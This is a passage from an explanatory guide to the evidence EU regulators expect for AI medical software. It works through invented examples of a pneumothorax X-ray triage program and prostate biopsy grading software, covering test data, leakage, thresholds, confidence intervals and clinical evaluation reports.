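For each data set, Team-NB and IG-NB expect the manufacturer to describe every source, including the clinics and the devices that took the images. They also expect it to give the number of records, explain why that number is sufficient, and show that the data represent the target patients, where appropriate by comparison with official statistics, publications or registries. For the pneumothorax program, a table of age, sex, hospital, X-ray machine and patient position would cover much of this. IMDRF lists equipment, its settings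 and collection sites among the things that data should represent. It also notes that recording age and sex can help users understand performance even when the model doesn't need them for training.

Inclusion and exclusion criteria can be clinical or technical. The company includes frontal chest X-rays of adults from emergency departments and excludes files that the program would reject. It also excludes test images that show a chest drain, the tube that lets trapped air out, because those patients have already been treated. According to IMDRF, a manufacturer should define such criteria before collecting the data, or before analysing them if the images already exist. Otherwise a developer could see that the network fails on blurred images and then find a reason to exclude them. Team-NB and IG-NB also want a procedure to ensure that excluded records are absent from the set.

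Cleaning the data can create a similar problem. If the company deletes every image with a missing data field, its test set will be tidier than the hospitals' archives. IMDRF advises manufacturers to use the anomalies they find during cleaning in their risk analysis, because the same anomalies may occur in the deployed model's inputs. One example is the company's rule of treating an image as a portable film when the relevant field is blank.

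Developers often enlarge a training set with altered copies, for instance by rotating an X-ray slightly or changing its brightness, and some also generate synthetic images. IMDRF asks developers to document the method and its justification, and suggests tagging synthetic data when they are created so that nobody later mistakes them for real patient data. The company uses rotated copies only in training, and all 1,000 test images come from different people.

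### Labels and agreement between readers

The company's reference standard for a pneumothorax is the judgment of radiologists, who label the X-rays with access to any later scans and reports but not to the program's output. A CT scan shows small pockets of air that an X-ray can miss, but few emergency patients have one soon after their X-ray, and those who do tend to be more seriously ill or harder to diagnose. A test set limited to them would have better labels, but its patients would be less typical.

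IMDRF's fifth principle is that the manufacturer should document why it chose its reference standard and understand the standard's limitations. Team-NB and IG-NB ask how many labellers there are, what training they have, how the manufacturer checks their competence and reviews their labels for errors, and whether they remain "capable and willing to perform" throughout the work. BSI also asks how labellers achieve and maintain their competence.

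The questionnaire names no measure of agreement. The company uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two radiologists label the 1,000 test images independently. Both see a pneumothorax on 180 images and neither sees one on 770. They disagree on the other 50, with each radiologist alone seeing a pneumothorax on 25, so each has labelled 205 images positive. Observed agreement is 95%. Two readers who each picked 205 images at random would agree on about 67.4% of the 1,000, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or about 0.85.

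A third radiologist labels the 50 disputed images, 20 as positive and 30 as negative, which brings the totals to 200 and 800. The first two radiologists therefore disagreed on one in ten of the images labelled positive for pneumothorax. Reporting only the final 200 would hide this, so the company keeps the original readings to let a reviewer see how the program performs with and without the disputed images.

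### Keeping the answers out of the training

Leakage occurs when a network learns something during development that improves its test results but won't help it with new patients. The simplest case is when images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. Someone who spends a week in hospital may have eight X-rays, all showing the same ribs and pacemaker. If the company splits the images at random, some of the eight end up in each set, and the network can score well by recognising the patient. The company therefore assigns each patient to only one set. It also uses only one test image per patient, because the usual confidence intervals assume independent cases.

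The hospital an image comes from can also leak information about the diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley, Liu and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. They trained a model on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, then tested it on unseen images from those two and on images from Indiana University's network. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.931 at the two training institutions and 0.815 at Indiana.

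Differences in how common pneumonia was partly explain the loss in performance. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% at the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify the source of an image almost perfectly, so it could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone. Knowing the hospital didn't help with images from Indiana. Performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals in only three of the five comparisons. The network is also old, and its results don't show how release 2.3 will perform. But no test on images from the original hospitals, however large, would have revealed the problem.

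This is why the company tests the model on images from hospitals G, H and J, which supplied no training or tuning images. IMDRF's fourth principle is that manufacturers should address any dependence between training and test data that arises from patients, sites or the way the data were acquired, and that the extent of testing on outside data should be proportionate to risk. For the tuberculosis program under the IVDR, the equivalent would be testing on data from outside laboratories with their own staining methods and microscopes.

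Another kind, label leakage, occurs when the input itself gives away the label. Team-NB and IG-NB expect the manufacturer to investigate and rule it out. For pneumothorax, an obvious possible source is the chest drain, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. For *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon, Carneiro and colleagues, 2020), a radiologist marked which pneumothorax images in the test set of a large public collection showed a drain. A neural network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on images with a drain, where doctors already knew about the pneumothorax, and 0.77 on images without one. The company excludes test images with drains, so they cannot inflate its result in the same way.

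Leakage can also come from a pretrained model. The university spin-off that trained the first version of the network may have started from a model that another group had trained on public X-rays. If hospital G had contributed to that public collection, it might include X-rays of some test patients. Team-NB and IG-NB want manufacturers to describe any pretrained model and show why it suits the task. The company should also find out which images the other group used to train the model.

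### Choosing the model and locking the threshold

The file must explain why the company chose this network. Team-NB and IG-NB suggest comparing several models, and they want a specific explanation if the manufacturer passed over a simpler one that is easier to interpret. For the pneumothorax program, the company can explain briefly that a simpler model using hand-defined image features missed many more cases in the tuning set. The company also records the rejected models' results and the chosen network's architecture and training settings.

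BSI also expects a record linking each model to the datasets used to produce it. The company can then show, for example, that model file 14 came from version 6 of the training set, and can reproduce the test if a reviewer doubts it. Explaining individual outputs is harder, and Team-NB lists a manufacturer's inability to do so among the common faults in files for machine-learning devices. Yet the questionnaire's detailed questions about explanations mostly concern data in tables, where it is easier to say which value influenced the result than for an X-ray.

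The network scores each image from 0 to 1, and the program flags images that reach the operating threshold. The company uses the tuning set to set this threshold at 0.42 for images from fixed machines and 0.30 for those from portable machines.

The company must lock these values before the test. Suppose the program found 176 of the 200 pneumothoraces at a slightly higher threshold, and the company then lowered the threshold until the program found 180. The company would have fitted the threshold to these 200 images, and the program would probably do worse on the next 200, but the report would contain the same table as an honest test. To show that it locked the values, the company needs a dated record, made before anyone ran the program on the test set, that identifies the model file, both thresholds and the code that prepares the images.

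Version 1 of the questionnaire has no question about locking the threshold, but it requires manufacturers to document how they kept test data out of training and tuning. Choosing a threshold is a form of tuning, so the duty to lock it follows from this requirement. IMDRF also places the acceptance criteria and statistical methods in the planning step. The company sets them out in its protocol, VAL-01, which requires the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to be at least 85% for sensitivity and at least 88% for specificity.

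### The result and its margin of error

The program produces these results on the test set:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 64 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 736 | 756 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of pneumothoraces that the program flags, 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of images without one that it leaves unflagged, 736 of 800, or 92%. Another 1,000 patients would give slightly different figures, so the company calculates a range for each with the Wilson formula, where p is the observed share, n the number of images it is based on, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

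[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For sensitivity, p is 0.9 and n is 200, since only the 200 images with a pneumothorax count, not the other 800. The interval runs from about 85.1% to 93.4%, so the program meets the limit of 85%. The interval for specificity runs from 89.9% to 93.7%.

If the company had collected only 100 pneumothoraces and the program had found 90 of them, sensitivity would again be 90%, but the lower end of the interval would be about 82.6% and the program would fail. It would have needed to find 92 to pass. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the number of positive images, which "tested on 1,000 X-rays" doesn't give.

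Even with 200 positives, the program passed by a single image. Had it found 179, the lower end of the interval would have been 84.5% and the program would have failed. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), would still have given 85.3% and a pass, which is why the protocol has to name the method in advance. The result also depends on the third radiologist's decisions about the 50 disputed images. The company was somewhat lucky, because a program whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has only slightly better than an even chance of finding 180 or more out of 200. A more cautious company would have collected more positives to reduce the risk of failing by chance.

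### What a flag means in an ordinary department

A radiologist who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, and in the test set it is 180 of 244, or about 74%. But the company built a set in which 20% of the images show a pneumothorax. It had a good reason, since at a rate of 2% it would have needed about 10,000 images to find 200 positives. The predictive value depends on that rate, the prevalence:

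predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a prevalence of 2%, the positive predictive value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0784), or about 19%. Out of 1,000 images, 20 show a pneumothorax, and the program flags 18 of them along with about 78 of the other 980. The program is as accurate as it was in the test, but there are far more images without a pneumothorax on which it can be wrong. At a prevalence of 1% the value falls to about 10%, and at 5% it rises to about 37%.

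The manufacturer judges in the clinical evaluation whether one correct flag in five is good enough for a worklist. The test documentation must at least state the prevalence next to the predictive value. If the manufacturer promised in its sales brochure that three in four flags are correct, a hospital would find only one in five correct and reasonably conclude that its copy was faulty.

### Portable films

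The company's risk file lists portable films as a hazard, so the protocol requires separate results for them. Of the 200 pneumothoraces in the test set, 40 are on portable films.

| Machine | Pneumothoraces | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 40 | 31 | 77.5% | 62.5% to 87.7% |
| Fixed | 160 | 149 | 93.1% | 88.1% to 96.1% |

The difference is almost 16 percentage points, but its size is uncertain because the test included only 40 positive portable films. The 95% interval, by Newcombe's method, runs from about 4 to 31 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The program was already using the lower threshold for portable films, so the first control for hazard H-12 is not sufficient by itself.

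Given this split, the overall sensitivity of 90% applies only where a fifth of pneumothoraces are on portable films. In a hospital that X-rays more of its sickest patients in bed, overall sensitivity would be closer to the 77.5% for portable films. If the sensitivity for each type of film stayed the same there, the overall figure would drop below 85% once more than about 52% of pneumothoraces were on portable films.

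Team-NB and IG-NB expect manufacturers to report performance separately for different features as well as overall. Version 1 contains this question twice, in nearly the same words, but sets no limit on how far a subgroup may fall behind. The company's protocol also had no limit for portable films, so the program passed. It would have failed if the protocol had set a minimum of 85% for each type of machine. Team-NB lists failure to validate fairness for all patient groups as a common fault. A reviewer could reasonably ask why a hazard with its own number in the risk file had no pass mark.

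Choosing the subgroups before the test also matters, because a company that compares 20 of them afterwards will probably find one that looks poor by chance, and could leave out one that looks poor for a real reason. The protocol included the portable films because radiologists already knew why they are difficult.

If the company lowers the portable threshold again, it has to test the new threshold on new images, because it has already seen the results on these 40. To show a lower bound of 85% with an observed sensitivity of 90%, it would need about 200 pneumothoraces on portable films, five times as many as it has. If it releases version 2.3 in the meantime, it has to assume in the risk file that the program misses about 23% of pneumothoraces on portable films, and possibly as many as 37%. Section 6.2 of the instructions should give both sensitivities and the number of images used to calculate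 each.

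## The clinical evaluation report under the MDR

The test in VAL-03 shows how often the pneumothorax program flags the right images, but not whether patients benefit when a hospital installs it. The company must answer that question in its clinical evaluation. Under Article 61 of the MDR, manufacturers must show, with sufficient clinical evidence, that a device meets the relevant safety and performance requirements in normal use and that its balance of benefit and risk is acceptable. The article sets no general amount of evidence, so the manufacturer must justify the amount it uses.

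The European Commission's *Clinical Evaluation* (2016), better known as MEDDEV 2.7/1 revision 4, is the main guide to clinical evaluation. Manufacturers usually begin the evaluation during development, to find out which data they still need, and continue it as long as the device is on sale. The clinical evaluation report gives the findings at one point in that process. If a company had a medical writer assemble the report from the finished file a month before submission, and nobody had looked for gaps earlier, it would be too late to run the studies that could fill them, even if the report contained every expected heading.

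### From plan to conclusion

Annex XIV Part A of the MDR sets out the steps, and MEDDEV 2.7/1 describes what the report should record about each.

| Step | Work for the pneumothorax program | What the report records |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Define the patients, the expected benefit and the criteria for accepting the risks | Scope, claims and releases covered |
| Search | Gather the company's own data, including complaints about earlier releases, and search the literature | Search strategy and the data found |
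| Appraise | Judge the quality and relevance of each data set and give it a weight | Criteria, weights and reasons for rejecting data |
| Fill gaps | Run studies on questions the existing data leave open | Study results, with references to the full reports |
| Analyse and conclude | Weigh benefits against risks for every part of the intended purpose | Conclusions, remaining gaps and questions for follow-up after release |

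The evaluators may have to go back a step, for example when a published study reveals a risk that the plan did not cover.

The European Union requires the plan to describe the intended clinical benefits in detail, with specific outcome measures. The company writes that radiologists will open X-rays showing a pneumothorax sooner, and it measures the minutes between an image arriving in the worklist and a radiologist opening it. A general claim that the software "improves workflow" would be much harder to test. The plan must also list the parameters for judging the balance of benefit and risk, and include a clinical development plan that runs from early studies to follow-up after release.

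BSI expects the evaluation to follow the plan, and the report's contents to match the plan's. If the company promises data on waiting times in its plan but reports only sensitivity and specificity, a reviewer can spot the gap without knowing about neural networks.

Readers of the report should also be able to tell which statements rest on data and which are the evaluators' opinions. For example, "The program flagged 180 of 200 pneumothoraces" rests on VAL-03, while "This is good enough for a worklist" is an opinion, so the evaluators have to give their reasons.

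### Three questions about software

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), or MDCG 2020-1, divides the evidence into valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. Manufacturers do not have to work through them in that order.

A valid clinical association exists if the software's output is connected with its intended condition and the medical community accepts that connection or scientific literature describes it. The guidance gives the example of an app that uses a phone's sensors to measure sleep quality and predict whether pressurised-air treatment will help a patient with sleep apnoea. The literature links sleep quality with general well-being but not firmly with treatment success, so the manufacturer has to produce its own data to support the prediction.

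For the pneumothorax program, the association is well established on upright images, since doctors routinely diagnose the condition from them. The signs are harder to see on portable films, so the company cites separate literature for those. This literature shows that an X-ray contains the necessary information, but not that the network uses it. The company could cite the same literature for a network that had only learned to recognise chest drains.

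Technical performance is the software's ability to turn its input into the intended output accurately, reliably and precisely. Manufacturers can demonstrate it with software tests, curated databases or stored patient data. The guidance also lists security, human factors and generalisability, which means that performance measured on one dataset extends to the wider patient population. The company cites its software and security tests and the results from three hospitals that supplied no training images. It also reports the weaker result on portable films.

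Clinical performance is the software's ability to produce clinically relevant output with the intended patients, users and settings. The output may be relevant because it improves a patient's health, helps with a diagnosis or improves patient management. The guidance lists diagnostic sensitivity and specificity here, so the VAL-03 results also count as evidence of clinical performance. But the company claims that the software saves time, which VAL-03 didn't measure.

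The company therefore uses SIM-02, its replay of past worklists. (The figures are invented.) In the original order, images waited 48 minutes on average. With the program, flagged images waited 12 minutes, a saving of 36. At a prevalence of 2%, the program flags about 96 of every 1,000 images, which saves 96 × 36 = 3,456 minutes. The flags don't make radiologists read any faster, so the same total is added to the waits of the other 904 images, about 3.8 minutes each.

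Of the 20 patients with a pneumothorax, 18 have their images read 36 minutes sooner. The other 2 wait about 4 minutes longer, as do 902 patients without a pneumothorax, some of whom may have another urgent condition. Most radiologists would probably accept this trade-off. These figures are averages, and a few patients may wait much longer, so the report should also give the longest waits. The replay assumes that radiologists open flagged images first, so the company needs evidence from real users that they do.

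### Which guidance is current

MEDDEV 2.7/1 revision 4 dates from June 2016 and interprets the directives that the MDR replaced. The European Commission never rewrote it for the MDR, but it remains in use. Pritchard, in *Clinical evaluation reports*, describes it as a stepping stone to the MDR, and *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* notes that the MDR made parts of this non-binding guide into law. MDCG 2020-6, the guidance on devices certified under the old directives, has an appendix listing the sections of MEDDEV 2.7/1 that are still relevant, according to the Commission's *Background note on the relationship between MDCG 2020-6 and MEDDEV 2.7/1* (2022). Where MEDDEV 2.7/1 and the MDR differ, the MDR prevails.

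The software guidance, MDCG 2020-1, has not changed either. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG guidance, in plain English*, which runs to November 2026, lists it and MDCG 2020-5, the guidance on equivalence, as current and shows no revision of either.

ISO 18969, a forthcoming standard, may replace parts of MEDDEV 2.7/1. Its draft, ISO's *Clinical evaluation of medical devices* (2025), completed its enquiry stage on 9 March 2026, and publication is expected on 11 July 2027. Donawa's *ISO/DIS 18969* (2026) describes the draft's approach as a structured process that starts during product development and connects with the manufacturer's other processes. Until the standard is published, a company can use the draft to prepare but cannot claim conformity with it. IPN's *New ISO update for medical devices* reports that the fourth edition of ISO 14155, the standard for conducting clinical investigations, came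 out in March 2026 with an updated definition of clinical performance. MEDDEV 2.7/1 still cites the 2011 edition, so a company that copies its reference list will cite an outdated standard.

### Routes to clinical evidence

| Route | Main condition | Use for the pneumothorax program |
|---|---|---|
| Own clinical investigation | Required by default in class III and for implants; in other classes, needed if other data leave gaps | Measuring waiting times with the program on and off |
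| Retrospective study | Enough good data from the target population | Testing accuracy and how radiologists respond to flags |
| Published literature | Direct proof only if it concerns this device or an equivalent one | Establishing the state of the art and known hazards |
| Equivalence | Matching technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and sufficient access to data | Reusing data from an earlier release |
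| Article 61(10) | A justification for relying on non-clinical tests alone; closed to class III devices and implants | Hard to defend |

VAL-03 is a retrospective study, because the hospitals took the X-rays before the test. A strict reader of the MDR could object that it is not a clinical investigation, which by definition involves human subjects, and that its results are therefore not clinical data. MDCG 2020-1 supports the company, because it lists both retrospective and prospective studies as sources of evidence and applies the formal rules on investigations to retrospective studies "as far as appropriate". The company should still explain in its plan why the results count as clinical data, since data outside the legal definition cannot serve as clinical evidence.

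A retrospective study can also include users. For example, twelve radiologists could work through 400 stored images in a simulated worklist, once with flags and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. This would show whether they notice the flags and, unlike VAL-03 and the replay, whether they read unflagged images less carefully because they trust the program. It would not reproduce the phone calls and other interruptions of a night shift.

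In a clinical investigation, the company would install the program in working departments and measure the results. The European Commission generally gives the most weight to well-designed randomised trials with representative patients and users, but accepts that they may not always be feasible.

Under Article 61(10), a manufacturer can rely on non-clinical tests alone if it is not appropriate to demonstrate conformity with clinical data. It has to justify this from its risk management, the interaction between device and body, the intended clinical performance and its claims, and it still has to carry out a clinical evaluation and write a report. The route may look attractive for software that never touches a patient, and one example in MDCG 2020-1 seems encouraging. The Medical Device Coordination Group accepts a usability assessment, together with the clinical association and technical results,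 for a program that finds organs and other structures in CT scans.

The pneumothorax program is a weaker candidate. Its risk file lists death as a possible harm, its maker claims that it shortens patients' waits, and suitable X-rays are available in hospital archives. The maker also already has some clinical data, so it would have difficulty explaining why such data are inappropriate.

### Equivalence between two trained networks

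A manufacturer may use clinical data from another device if it can show that the devices are equivalent. Under Annex XIV, the clinical condition and the kind of user must be the same. Other characteristics, including software algorithms, must be similar enough that safety and performance would not differ in a clinically significant way. The biological criteria concern materials in contact with the body, so they matter little for software.

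The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Clinical Evaluation* (2020), or MDCG 2020-5, tells manufacturers to compare algorithms by functional principle, clinical performance and intended purpose. They do not have to compare the code if it was developed in line with international standards. They must compare their device with a defined version of the other device, and may not combine the best-matching parts of several devices into a hypothetical equivalent device.

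Suppose a competitor sells a program that also uses a neural network to flag pneumothorax on frontal X-rays, and a published study gives its sensitivity as 90%, the same as the manufacturer's own program. The two programs share a functional principle and purpose, but they can make different mistakes even if their networks have the same design, because most of a network's behaviour comes from weights learned from its training images. If each missed 20 of the same 200 pneumothoraces and none of the misses overlapped, both would have a sensitivity of 90%, but they would disagree on 40 of the 200 images. One might miss small pneumothoraces in young adults, and the other might miss them on portable films.

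To exclude such differences, the company would have to run both programs on the same images, and the competitor has little reason to help. For class III devices and implants, a manufacturer that relies on another company's device to avoid a clinical investigation needs a contract giving it continuing access to the technical documentation. Class IIb software doesn't require this contract, but the company must still show sufficient access to the data. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-5* says that what a manufacturer needs to know includes inputs, outputs, logic, performance, failure modes and validation, and that labels, journal papers and marketing pages rarely provide enough. The Johner Institute's *MDCG 2020-5* raises the question in its subtitle of whether the guidance ends the equivalence route. No rule forbids claiming equivalence to a competitor's network, but the guidance makes it very nearly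 impossible.

There is still a good case for keeping the route open. A company with access to both networks can compare them more directly than it could compare two hip implants, because it can run both on the same 1,000 patients and count every disagreement. Release 2.2 of the company's own program is a realistic candidate for this. If releases 2.2 and 2.3 flag almost the same images and display the flag in the same way, data on how quickly radiologists responded to release 2.2 remain informative about release 2.3. The accuracy test takes little enough effort to repeat for every retrained network, but repeating the response-time study would take up radiologists' time, and the company would probably learn little from it.

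If a manufacturer cannot demonstrate equivalence to a competitor's device, the Medical Device Coordination Group still accepts data from that device, provided it is similar, for identifying hazards, describing the state of the art, choosing outcome measures and setting the minimum benefit that counts as clinically relevant.

### The literature section

The evaluators write a protocol before they search. MEDDEV 2.7/1 suggests building the question from the patients, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes:

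> In adults who have a frontal chest X-ray in an emergency department, does software that flags suspected pneumothorax, compared with a worklist without flags, shorten the time until a radiologist reads the image, and how many cases does it miss?

The protocol names the databases and gives reasons for choosing them. MEDLINE, the main free database of medical papers, is a good starting point but may not cover European journals completely, so the company also searches Embase and the Cochrane register of trials. Trial registries can reveal unpublished studies. The websites of European authorities and the US Food and Drug Administration list safety notices about similar devices.

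Next comes the exact search string, with its limits and dates. One for the pneumothorax program could read:

> (pneumothora\* AND (radiograph\* OR x-ray\* OR xray\*) AND (deep learning OR neural network\* OR artificial intelligence OR machine learning OR computer-aided)).ti,ab.

The asterisks allow different word endings, and the last part restricts the search to titles and abstracts. The string contains no outcome words such as "accurate" or "faster", which could bias the search towards studies with good results.

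One search is not enough. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network detected pneumothorax less well on images without chest drains. The report should include unfavourable studies like this one, but the search string could easily miss it because the paper's title contains neither "pneumothorax" nor "X-ray". The study by Zech and colleagues, on the loss of accuracy at outside hospitals, concerned pneumonia rather than pneumothorax. The company therefore runs a broader search for failures of networks that read chest X-rays and checks the references of the papers it includes.

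Suppose the searches find 412 different papers. The evaluators exclude 341 after reading the titles and abstracts and obtain the full text of the other 71. They then exclude 24 that cover only CT or ultrasound, 17 that cover only children and 11 that give no separate results for pneumothorax, which leaves 19. The report gives these numbers and reasons so another person can repeat the search and select roughly the same papers. Software can do some of this screening, but the evaluators remain responsible for the selection.

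The evaluators then appraise each paper for the quality of its methods and its relevance to the device, using criteria they set in advance. They may not skip this because a paper appeared in a famous journal. Four of the invented papers show how the weights can differ:

| Study | Result | Main weakness | Weight and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: before-and-after study in four hospitals | Flagged images read 22 minutes sooner | One hospital hired a night radiologist at the same time | Medium; benchmark for waiting times |
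| B: stored images from three countries | Sensitivity 88% | Few details about portable machines | High; benchmark for accuracy |
| C: portable films from one intensive care unit | Sensitivity 61% | Only 31 pneumothoraces | Low for accuracy, high for identifying hazards |
| D: a manufacturer's own study | Sensitivity 97% | Test patients also appeared in the training set | None for accuracy; reason recorded |

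The evaluators include Study C, although it is small and its patients come from intensive care rather than an emergency department, because it supports the concern about portable films in hazard H-12. Annex XIV requires manufacturers to consider unfavourable data, and the Commission notes that a paper too weak to prove performance may still contain useful safety data. The evaluators also explain why they don't use the study's 61% figure as a benchmark.

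### Criteria set before the results

The literature also establishes the state of the art, which is the standard for judging the program. Under MDCG 2020-1, the state of the art need not be the most advanced technology. For the pneumothorax program, it includes practice in departments without such software as well as competing products.

The company uses the benchmarks to set acceptance criteria in its evaluation plan. In the example, it requires correctly flagged images to be read at least 15 minutes sooner on average and unflagged images no more than 5 minutes later. In the replay, correctly flagged images were read 36 minutes sooner and unflagged images 3.8 minutes later, so the program meets both criteria. The 85% limit for the lower end of the sensitivity interval should come from the same literature, so the company has to finish its first literature search before it runs the accuracy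 test. This is another reason to start the evaluation early.

The plan sets no minimum sensitivity for portable films, where the result was 77.5%, and it is too late to set one for this test. The evaluators can instead estimate how the weakness affects patients. If the time savings from the replay also apply to portable films, patients with a pneumothorax gain an average of about 27 minutes (0.775 × 36 − 0.225 × 3.8). Even at 62.5%, the lower end of the interval, the gain is about 21 minutes.

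So the program can miss many pneumothoraces on portable films and still help these patients on average. This is true only if radiologists read unflagged images as carefully as before. If a missing flag reassured them and they overlooked a pneumothorax they would otherwise have seen, the harm could be far greater than a wait of 4 minutes. The report should state this assumption and cite the reader study that tested it. If there is no such study, the evaluators must decide whether the company has to fill that gap before release or can do so afterwards.

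### Who may carry out the evaluation

The European Commission expects evaluators to have a relevant degree and five years of documented professional experience, or ten years of experience if the task does not require a degree. The manufacturer must document and justify any exception. Together, the evaluators should know research methods and statistics, literature databases, the regulations and medical writing, as well as the device's technology and the diagnosis and treatment of the condition.

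Few people have all of these skills, so the company forms a team of an emergency radiologist, a statistician, an information specialist and an engineer who understands neural networks. Each provides a CV and a declaration of interests. If the radiologist also labelled the test images, they should declare it, because they would be judging a result that depends partly on their own labels. The evaluators check that the report states their analysis and opinions accurately and then sign it.

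### How much prospective evidence AI needs

According to MDCG 2020-1, manufacturers may need a prospective study, which follows patients from the time the study begins, if the software's output affects clinical outcomes or patient management decisions. Otherwise, a retrospective analysis may be more appropriate. The company would prefer a retrospective analysis, but it classified the program in class IIb by arguing that the flag "drives clinical management". It would contradict that argument if it told the same notified body that the flag has no effect on patient management.

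The argument for prospective studies is that tests on stored images don't show how hospital staff use the software. A network can stay accurate while users overlook its flags or a department reorganises its shifts around them. However, a prospective study may take so long that the company replaces the network before the results appear. The Johner Institute argues that obtaining clinical data on the device itself or an equivalent product often makes little sense for software, and sees MDCG 2020-1 as a possible alternative. Software can also collect data on its own use after release more easily than most devices can.

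The choice of outcome greatly affects the size and cost of a trial. If delays lead to the death of 1 in 200 patients with a pneumothorax and the program halves that, a trial would need about 9,400 such patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a prevalence of 2%, finding enough patients for both groups would take about 940,000 X-rays. A trial of waiting times can be far smaller. Three departments that each take 100 chest X-rays a day would see about 360 pneumothoraces in 60 days, which would probably be enough to detect an average saving of 15 minutes if the program ran on randomly chosen days. But waiting time is a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for the outcome that matters to patients, so the company has to show from the literature that shorter waits are likely to reduce harm.

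CORE-MD, an EU project on evidence for high-risk devices, tried to settle the question more systematically. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* describes a group led by the European Society of Cardiology with a federation of orthopaedic societies, with statisticians, patients' representatives, regulators and notified bodies among its members. In 2025, Rademakers and colleagues published the project's proposed risk score for AI devices, which is built around the three components of MDCG 2020-1. A high score means the manufacturer should carry out extensive clinical investigations before approval, while a low score means it could do less beforehand and collect more evidence after release.

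With such a score, a manufacturer could estimate the expected evidence before designing its studies, and two notified bodies would be less likely to make different demands of similar products. But the score depends on judgements that a number can conceal. For the pneumothorax program, the urgency of the condition would raise the score, while having a radiologist read every image would lower it. Two assessors could weigh these factors differently and each report a precise total. The score would also add another scale to the MDR's risk classes without any legal force of its own, so it would be unclear whether the class or the score should prevail for a class IIb device with a high score.

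Another objection is that the evidence collected on low-scoring devices after release may not include missed cases, because hospitals seldom check unflagged images against a better reference standard. A company that postpones its accuracy study until after release may therefore learn a lot about false flags but very little about missed pneumothoraces.

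## The performance evaluation report under the IVDR

Software that analyses specimens needs a performance evaluation under the IVDR instead of a clinical evaluation. Both processes start with a plan, draw on literature and studies, and end with a report that weighs benefit against risk. Because of these similarities, a manufacturer may be tempted to reuse its clinical evaluation report template and change only the title.

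A performance evaluation report written from a clinical evaluation template would fail on structure before anyone judged the evidence. Annex XIII of the IVDR requires the report to include separate reports on scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance, and an assessment of them. Article 56 also requires manufacturers to evaluate interferences and cross-reactions, in which something else in the specimen distorts the result or mimics the target. A clinical evaluation template normally has no heading for these.

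### Software that grades prostate biopsies

To check for prostate cancer, a urologist takes thin cores of tissue with a needle. A laboratory slices and stains them, and a pathologist examines the slides. If there is cancer, the pathologist assigns a grade group from 1 (least aggressive) to 5, based on how the glands look. Doctors can often just monitor a group 1 cancer, but higher groups more often lead to treatment.

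Suppose another invented company sells software that reads scanned slides:

> The software automatically analyses digital images of stained prostate needle biopsies from men with suspected prostate cancer. It marks suspected cancer and proposes a grade group from 1 to 5 as an aid to diagnosis. A pathologist reviews every slide and decides on the grade.

This covers most of what the IVDR requires in an intended purpose, including what the device detects, its function, the specimen, the tested population and whether the device is automated.

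The software is in class C under Rule 3 in Annex VIII of the IVDR, which covers devices for the "screening, diagnosis, or staging of cancer". The software separates cancer from benign tissue, which is diagnosis. Its grading is arguably not staging, since a grade describes how abnormal the tissue looks and a stage describes how far the cancer has spread, but Rule 3 also separately covers the management of patients with a life-threatening disease. Class D doesn't apply because it is mainly for tests for dangerous infections and for blood and tissue matching.

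The pneumothorax company could change its software's class by replacing "prioritises" with "diagnoses", but the biopsy company couldn't do so with a similar rewording, because Rule 3 doesn't distinguish between software that decides on a grade and software that suggests one.

### Scientific validity

MDCG 2022-2, *Guidance on general principles of clinical evidence* (2022), explains the three parts of the evaluation. The IMDRF's draft international guidance (February 2026) uses the same parts.

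Scientific validity is the association between an analyte (the substance or marker a test measures) and a clinical condition. Software may have no analyte in the usual sense, so the MDCG looks at the software's claimed purpose instead, much as it does for valid clinical association under the MDR.

This report can be short for the grade groups because pathologists have used the underlying Gleason system since the 1960s and long-term studies link higher grades to worse outcomes. The company can cite textbooks, peer-reviewed papers and the positions of professional associations. It still needs a search protocol that would also find unfavourable results, such as studies in which pathologists disagreed about the grade.

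The work is much harder if the network finds something new. Suppose it detects a texture in the tissue around the tumour, and the company claims that this texture predicts whether the cancer will return. No textbook supports the claim, so the company needs a scientific rationale and new data. It could use archived biopsies from 1,000 men treated ten years ago and look up whose cancer returned. (All figures for the biopsy software are invented.)

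| Grade | Cancer returned, texture present | Cancer returned, texture absent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 80 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| High | 128 of 320 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| All men | 136 of 400 (34%) | 96 of 600 (16%) |

Overall, the cancer returned about twice as often in men with the texture, but within each grade it returned equally often with and without it. The network had found another sign of high-grade cancer, and the pathologist already reports the grade. The association is real, but it doesn't support a claim that the software adds information beyond the grade. To support that claim, the company would have to find a difference within the grades and then confirm it in men whose biopsies it had not used to find the texture.

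### Analytical performance

Analytical performance is a device's ability to detect or measure its target correctly. For software, the MDCG describes it in the same terms as technical performance under the MDR. Manufacturers should always demonstrate it with analytical performance studies. Published experience from routine testing can support those studies but not replace them.

The usual terms come from laboratory chemistry, so the company has to translate them:

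| Term | Blood test | Biopsy software |
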